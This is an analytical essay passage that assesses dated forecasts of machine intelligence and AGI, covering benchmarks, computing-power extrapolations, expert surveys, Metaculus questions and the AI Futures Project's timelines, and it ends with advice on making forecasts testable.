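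*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines the two measures used to report results. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. Partial accuracy is the average score over all 108 tasks, with credit for unfinished work. The two can differ widely. If each task had 20 independent checks and an agent passed each check 95 percent of the time, its partial accuracy would be 95 percent, but it would complete only 36 percent of the tasks (0.95²⁰).

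An employer would usually care more about the lower figure, since an expense claim with one wrong total may have to be redone. But people don't complete every task either. Human testers completed about 72 percent of the tasks in the first version of OSWorld, which were much shorter. The median time for OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show what share of people would finish the work correctly.

Harnesses complicate this test too. *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent run typed commands as well as click on the screen, while most of the official baselines use only the screen. A score from an agent that can run commands is weaker evidence of whether a machine can operate a computer as an office worker does.

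Companies often compare their models only with other models, not with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra the world's best computer-use model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's successor beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. The scores include partial credit, and a lead over Claude doesn't show whether either model outperforms the median professional.

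### Robots

Davidow and Malone's article was about robots, but most of these tests need no body. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad human abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the six that are physical or sensory, including touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors.

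That is a reasonable choice for a definition of AGI, but it makes a large difference to a claim about robots. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives the body half the weight:

G = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

Each score runs from 0 to 1. A program with full marks for every kind of reasoning but no ability to sense or move would score 0.5.

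Evidence from 2025 suggests that robots are still far behind people at ordinary housework. In April of that year, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported that a wheeled robot with two arms could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Healthy adults can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but the company acknowledged that the robot often made mistakes, both in deciding what to do and in doing it.

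In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that ended in late 2025, entrants' programs had to control a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winning program scored 26 percent, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had already completed all 50 tasks by operating the same simulated robot remotely, and the organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of this as training data. The robot's body was therefore capable of the work, and the main limitation was the program controlling it.

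Those people could practise and repeat failed attempts, so the contest isn't a strict human baseline. The results are also about a year old, and robots may have improved considerably since then. But the gap at the end of 2025 was wide, and widest in the kind of work people associate with robots.

### Scores against the median person

| Measure | Human group | Newest machine result | Above the median person? |
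|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway, shown as images | The test's norms | 145 (April 2026) | Yes |
| OECD literacy | Adults in the Survey of Adult Skills | Above 90% of adults (2021) | Yes, in experts' judgement |
| OECD numeracy | Adults in the Survey of Adult Skills | Above 57–88% of adults (2021) | Yes, in experts' judgement |
| Hendrycks score | A well-educated adult, as a standard | 57% (GPT-5, 2025) | In mathematics yes, in storing memories no |
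| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 volunteers, average about 60% | 91.25% (contest program, December 2026) | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 486 members of the public | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 486 members of the public | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) | Yes |
| BEHAVIOR household tasks | Remote operators, who completed all 50 tasks | 26% (late 2025) | Almost certainly not |

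OSWorld 2.0 is missing because a completion time can't be compared with a success rate.

### Was the 2025 date right?

The 2014 claim set a higher bar than the median, 90 percent of Americans, and the verdict depends on what "smarter" means.

If outscoring most people means getting a higher score on an IQ test, the best machines did so earlier than predicted. OpenAI's o1 reached the 90th percentile on the Mensa Norway puzzles in September 2024. But o1 read descriptions of the puzzles, the norms weren't American, and mid-2025 scores on unpublished puzzles or on pictures were below the 90th percentile. The claim was therefore right for the most favourable version of the test but unproven for stricter ones.

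The OECD's experts thought AI had reached the 90 percent mark in everyday literacy by 2021. Their estimates for numeracy went no higher than 88 percent. Models improved so much in mathematics over the next four years that they very likely reached 90 percent on written numeracy problems by 2025, though that is an inference from other tests.

If "smarter" means better across the range of mental abilities, the date was wrong. In 2025 GPT-5 couldn't remember a conversation from the day before, something nearly everyone can do. The best general-purpose model scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in early 2026. Astra overtook the median tester that September, nine months after the deadline. ARC Prize's comparison with the median doesn't establish that Astra passed the 90th percentile.

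The date was wrong by a wide margin for robots that do physical work. The best program in the BEHAVIOR Challenge scored about a quarter of the marks on chores that people had completed with the same simulated robot.

Taken literally, the claim was about the average computer. In 2025 that was a phone, laptop or server with no defined IQ, so no test could have settled the claim. In the version that came true, a few of the best AI systems outscored most people on one kind of test, in the format that suited them.

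## How were other dated forecasts made, and how have they fared?

The 2014 projection had no stated method, but other forecasters have explained how they reached their dates. They have modelled machine IQ directly, compared computers with brains, polled experts and extended recent trends.

### A model of machine IQ

In *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (2017), Scott, Solórzano and colleagues at the University of Denver's Pardee Center forecast machine IQ as far as 2100. They added AI to the center's computer model of population, energy, trade and other systems in 186 countries. They represented AI as six technologies, each scored from 0 (no development) to 10 (complete).

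| Technology | Score in 2015 | Meaning of a score of 10 | When it gets close to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things (connected devices) | 2 | Smart cities and homes are normal | about 2038 |
| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a person | about 2040 |
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a person | not stated |
| Language processing | 2 | Translates at human level and holds complex conversations | about 2050 |
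| Robotics | 1 or 2 (the paper gives both) | Does a wide range of tasks without preparation | about 2050 |
| Reasoning | 1 | Reasons and plans as well as a person | not stated |

Scott and colleagues estimated a yearly growth rate for each of six technologies from test results, investment, market forecasts and the number of research papers. In their model, growth slows as a score approaches 10, and general AI arrives when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five technologies reach 10. Machine IQ is about 60 at that point and climbs towards 200 as reasoning improves from 5 to 10.

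In the main run, machine IQ reaches about 60 around 2040, the human average between 2046 and 2050, 144 by about 2056 and 180 by 2090. It rises by about 5 points a year between 2040 and 2056, and by about 1 point a year after that. Machines would pass the 90th percentile in about 2052, more than 25 years after the date given by the 2014 projection.

The published results aren't quite consistent with the model's rules. Under those rules, general AI shouldn't arrive in 2040, because language and robotics approach 10 only around 2050. Scott and colleagues also describe a reasoning score of 10 as equal to human ability, although the model gives machines an IQ of about 200 at that point.

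They ran the model at other speeds too:

| Run | General AI arrives | Machine IQ in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | about 2040 | about 180 |
| Double pace | about 2030 | about 350 |
| Half pace | about 2051 | about 100 |
| 50 percent faster, same final IQ | 2035 to 2038 | about 180 |
| 50 percent slower, same final IQ | mid-2060s | about 150, still rising |

The main run takes 25 years from 2015 to reach general AI, so a run at half the pace should take about 50 years and reach it around 2065. The last run roughly matches that date. The other half-pace run gets there about 14 years sooner, even though its machines end the century with a lower IQ.

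Users can also change the growth rates by up to 1,000 percent to match their own expectations. This makes the model useful for exploring assumptions, but it can produce almost any date. Scott and colleagues note that their main run broadly agrees with surveys of experts, but this is weak support because they chose the growth rates knowing what the experts expected.

### Language arrived early

The model's forecast for language has turned out much too slow. The low score seemed reasonable in 2017, because a year earlier the best program in the first Winograd Schema Challenge had scored 58 percent, slightly better than guessing. The challenge tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. By 2019 several systems had passed 90 percent on such questions, according to *The Defeat of the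 Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues.

One part of the target was already nearly met when Scott and colleagues wrote. A score of 10 required about 95 percent accuracy in transcription, and their own list of achievements includes a Microsoft system that got 5.9 percent of words wrong on recorded telephone calls in 2016. Background noise and children's speech were still difficult, but a score of 2 out of 10 was low given that system's accuracy.

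The other main requirement was that the machine converse on subjects it had no special training in. Chatbots could do this by the mid-2020s, about 25 years early. By then the best models also outscored nearly everyone on the verbal part of the Wechsler adult test. Translation between less common languages may still fall short of the target.

The forecast for robotics may still prove right, since robots were still poor at household tasks at the end of 2025. The larger mistake was assuming that engineers would finish several narrow technologies and then combine them. Developers instead trained large models on text, and the same models improved at language, programming and mathematics together. Fully smart cities, which were supposed to come first, still don't exist.

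### Comparing computers with brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his dates on computing power. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, which he wrote in about 2008, he started with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well enough to compare it with a computer program. His estimate has four steps:

1. The retina checks about a million small regions for edges and movement, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
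2. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, about 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing tissue.
4. Multiplying the two gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

A home computer in 2008 managed about 10,000 MIPS, which Moravec reckoned was roughly enough to match a guppy. Matching a human required a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, the increase would take 27, 20 and 13 years respectively, and Moravec expected it to take 20 or 30.

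He matched later robots to more capable animals:

| Robot | Computing power | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like, by 2010 | 20,000 MIPS | Simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 MIPS | Learning from rewards and penalties |
| Monkey-like | 5 million MIPS | Rehearsing actions in a mental simulation |
| Human-like, by 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Abstract reasoning |

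This method tolerates large errors in the estimate for the brain. If the brain needed ten times as much computing power as estimated, the date would move by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at one doubling every 18 months. The forecast could be much further off if computing power alone isn't enough, because the calculation only predicts when computers will reach a given speed.

The hardware came sooner than Moravec expected. In 2022 a consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, could perform about 80 trillion calculations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second he estimated for the human brain. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card does many simple calculations in parallel. But this computing power did not produce a robot with a human mind, and robots in 2025 still made frequent mistakes at the chores he had expected them to do by 2010.

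Abstract reasoning has come before dependable housework, though Moravec expected it to come last. He knew that perception and movement were hard for computers, and explained that evolution had refined those abilities in animals for hundreds of millions of years. He also said that it would count against his main assumption if robots had as much computing power as the brain but still lacked a particular skill. Housework is currently such a skill, though better software could change this well before 2040.

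In March 2014, nine months before the Davidow and Malone article, the British roboticist Alan Winfield objected to a similarly dated forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outsmart people by 2029. In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is useless without a design and builders who know how to carry it out. This is a good objection to Moravec's method and to Marr's appeal to faster processors.

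Winfield also argued that intelligence depends on having a body, that a human mind needs years of development and care, and that people have several kinds of intelligence, including emotional and social. He expected progress to require whole new theories of intelligence and new engineering methods, and was confident that 15 years was too short.

His deadline is still about two years away. The evidence on household robots supports him so far, but he was probably wrong about how much theory engineers would need, since language models learned to write, program and solve unfamiliar problems without an agreed theory of intelligence. His remark that generalising to completely different problems "remains an elusive goal" is also much less true after the ARC-AGI-3 results.

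### Elon Musk's changing deadline

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly given short deadlines. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reports that Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029. In April 2024, Musk moved the date up to about the end of 2025.

| Forecast made | What AI would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
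| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

The January forecast comes from *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), and the September one from *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). In the 28 months between April 2024 and August 2026, the deadline moved back by 24 months.

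In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) quotes Musk's 2024 reasoning that AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, while software was also improving. At tenfold every nine months, hardware would have grown about 170-fold by the end of 2025. But Musk gave no rule for turning that growth into intelligence, so his deadline was a guess, as he acknowledged.

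Marcus says that the first forecast failed and that Musk simply pushed the date back. He is right about the failure if "smarter" covers the full range of mental abilities, since the leading models of 2025 couldn't form lasting memories. His claim that Musk only changed the date is less fair, because the two forecasts set different standards. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work but requires superhuman performance at every remaining task, which is stricter than being smarter overall.

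News reports made the target even less clear. Musk's post in August said AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) repeats that wording in its headline, but its summary says AI will "match or exceed" people in nearly all digital work. A system that only matched people in that work would meet the summary's standard but not Musk's.

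Marcus's own test has problems too. At the end of 2024 he proposed ten challenges for AI, and in September 2026 he judged that it had met "approximately zero" of them. One was to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The day after his post, results came out for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. With OpenAI's preferred settings, it beat the human baseline on nearly every level. Those games are simpler than commercial ones, but Marcus's verdict now looks too harsh for that challenge.

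### Surveys of experts

Surveys ask many people for probabilities instead of relying on one person's guess. Scott and colleagues list several early ones. In one from 2011, the 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence gave median dates of 2028 for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. A larger survey from 2014 gave 2022, 2040 and 2075. Attendees of such conferences may be unusually optimistic about the field, and people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

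Scott and colleagues also list Kurzweil and give his date for general AI as 2045. But in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level machines for 2029 and a much larger transformation of society for 2045. The mix-up adds 16 years to his forecast for human-level machines.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, a far larger change than one year of new evidence would normally justify.

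The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies the accuracy of forecasts, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

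The 2050 date is conditional, so the panel's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by then is about 40 percent (half of 80 percent), not 50 percent. A headline that gave only the year would make the panel seem more confident than it was.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website whose members forecast events and can revise their answers at any time. It has two long-running questions about general AI, each listing conditions that a single system must meet.

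| Condition | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge or reasoning | 90 percent on Winograd-type questions | An average of 90 percent on a broad set of exams |
| Technical skill | Top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | 90 percent on a set of programming problems |
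| Other | Explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, after limited practice | Assemble a complex model car from instructions |

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, wrote in 2025 that forecasters had cut their estimated wait for the stronger system from 50 years to five in four years. The October 2032 median is slightly later than that five-year wait implied.

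Under the weaker question's exact rules, an AI could have every ability on the list and still not qualify. The question requires a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest last held in 2019. It also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but developers train most language models on huge collections of web text that probably contain many more. The median of 2028 is therefore partly a forecast of whether somebody will build and test a system that meets these conditions.

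### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members forecast several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
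- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

These definitions describe what a company would prefer, so an outsider can't check them as easily as a test score. They also set a much higher standard than the 90th percentile of the population.

The group's early models extended METR's time horizons until they reached the length that an automated coder would need. The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the horizon doubles every four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. Such growth is called superexponential because it eventually exceeds any exponential curve.

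The blogger titotal criticised the *AI 2027* model in June 2025, partly for relying on this kind of curve. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger describes experimenting with the model's code and setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero, because it seemed suspect. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project admits a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms.

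In August 2026 the AI Futures Project accepted part of the objection, writing that disagreements about superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". It added that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

It therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed grows exponentially:

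U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is the current uplift, d is the doubling time in months, and t is the number of months from now. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

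| Current uplift | Doubling time | Wait for an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | Spring 2027 |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from a METR study that METR itself considered biased downwards. The last row uses a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The formula's inputs are uncertain enough to move the date by three years.

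Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement only modestly supports those dates, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views.

The forecasts have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*. This table shows the most recent changes for Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

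| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the change in April came mainly from faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one year. If time horizons double every four months, this cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

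The November revision followed METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the extra speed to AI, which they estimate raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Their August model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions.

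They then tried several ways of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Filtering their model's simulations to match the new estimate gave February 2027. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

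Most of these methods rely on a few months of data from one company, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn their main conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving their dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. He also thinks much of the evidence was available months before.

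### Errors in both directions

The AI Futures Project has compared its AI 2027 scenario with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

The average hides large differences. Second Thoughts, a blog, points out that by the group's own estimate, coding uplift was only 17 percent of the predicted amount. The 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Naam estimates that the real research tasks AI could complete were less than a hundredth as long as the original scenario predicted.

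Other forecasters have underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and AI experts when a machine would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median was 2035, with a 2.3 percent chance of it happening by 2025, while the experts' median was 2030, with an 8.6 percent chance by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

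Even a specialist who follows the field closely can greatly underestimate AI progress. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research says he did so for software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tests. He now puts it at about 20 times as long, and considers well over 100 times plausible. But he thinks the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tests.

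Forecasters have tended to set dates too late for language, mathematics and easily checked programming, and too early for robots and for unsupervised work with no clear test of success. These mistakes therefore don't suggest a single correction, such as adding five years to every date. The sample is small, though, and people remember striking failures better than dull forecasts that came true.

### How to make a forecast testable

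A testable forecast specifies the test, as in "90 percent on Winograd-type questions." If a forecast says only that machines will be "smarter than any human," both sides can claim they were right. A forecaster should also say whether the machine receives pictures or written descriptions, which software it may use and how many attempts it gets, because each of these has changed machines' scores by large amounts.

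It also names a human group, as FRI does with its 90th-percentile professional.

The forecast should show a range of growth rates and the date that each one gives. Scott and colleagues did this with their faster and slower runs, and readers could see that the date of 2040 depended on an estimated pace. Probabilities make the range more useful. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is

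(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent scores 0.84, both very poor. One question proves little, but an average over many questions can separate a good forecaster from a lucky one.

Finally, a forecast needs a resolution rule that specifies who will judge it, on what date and from what evidence, and what happens if nobody runs the test. A bet can serve the same purpose, because the two sides have to agree on the terms first. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

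The rule must also cover any conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, critics will call the forecast wrong and the project can say its condition wasn't met. The project could reduce that problem by stating in advance how much of a slowdown would void the forecast.

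Intermediate predictions let people check a forecast before its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated forecast, but says it would have been better if it had been more precise and included intermediate milestones. The post therefore restates the forecast so that it can be proved true or false, and describes the progress needed up to 2027 for the forecast to be on track.
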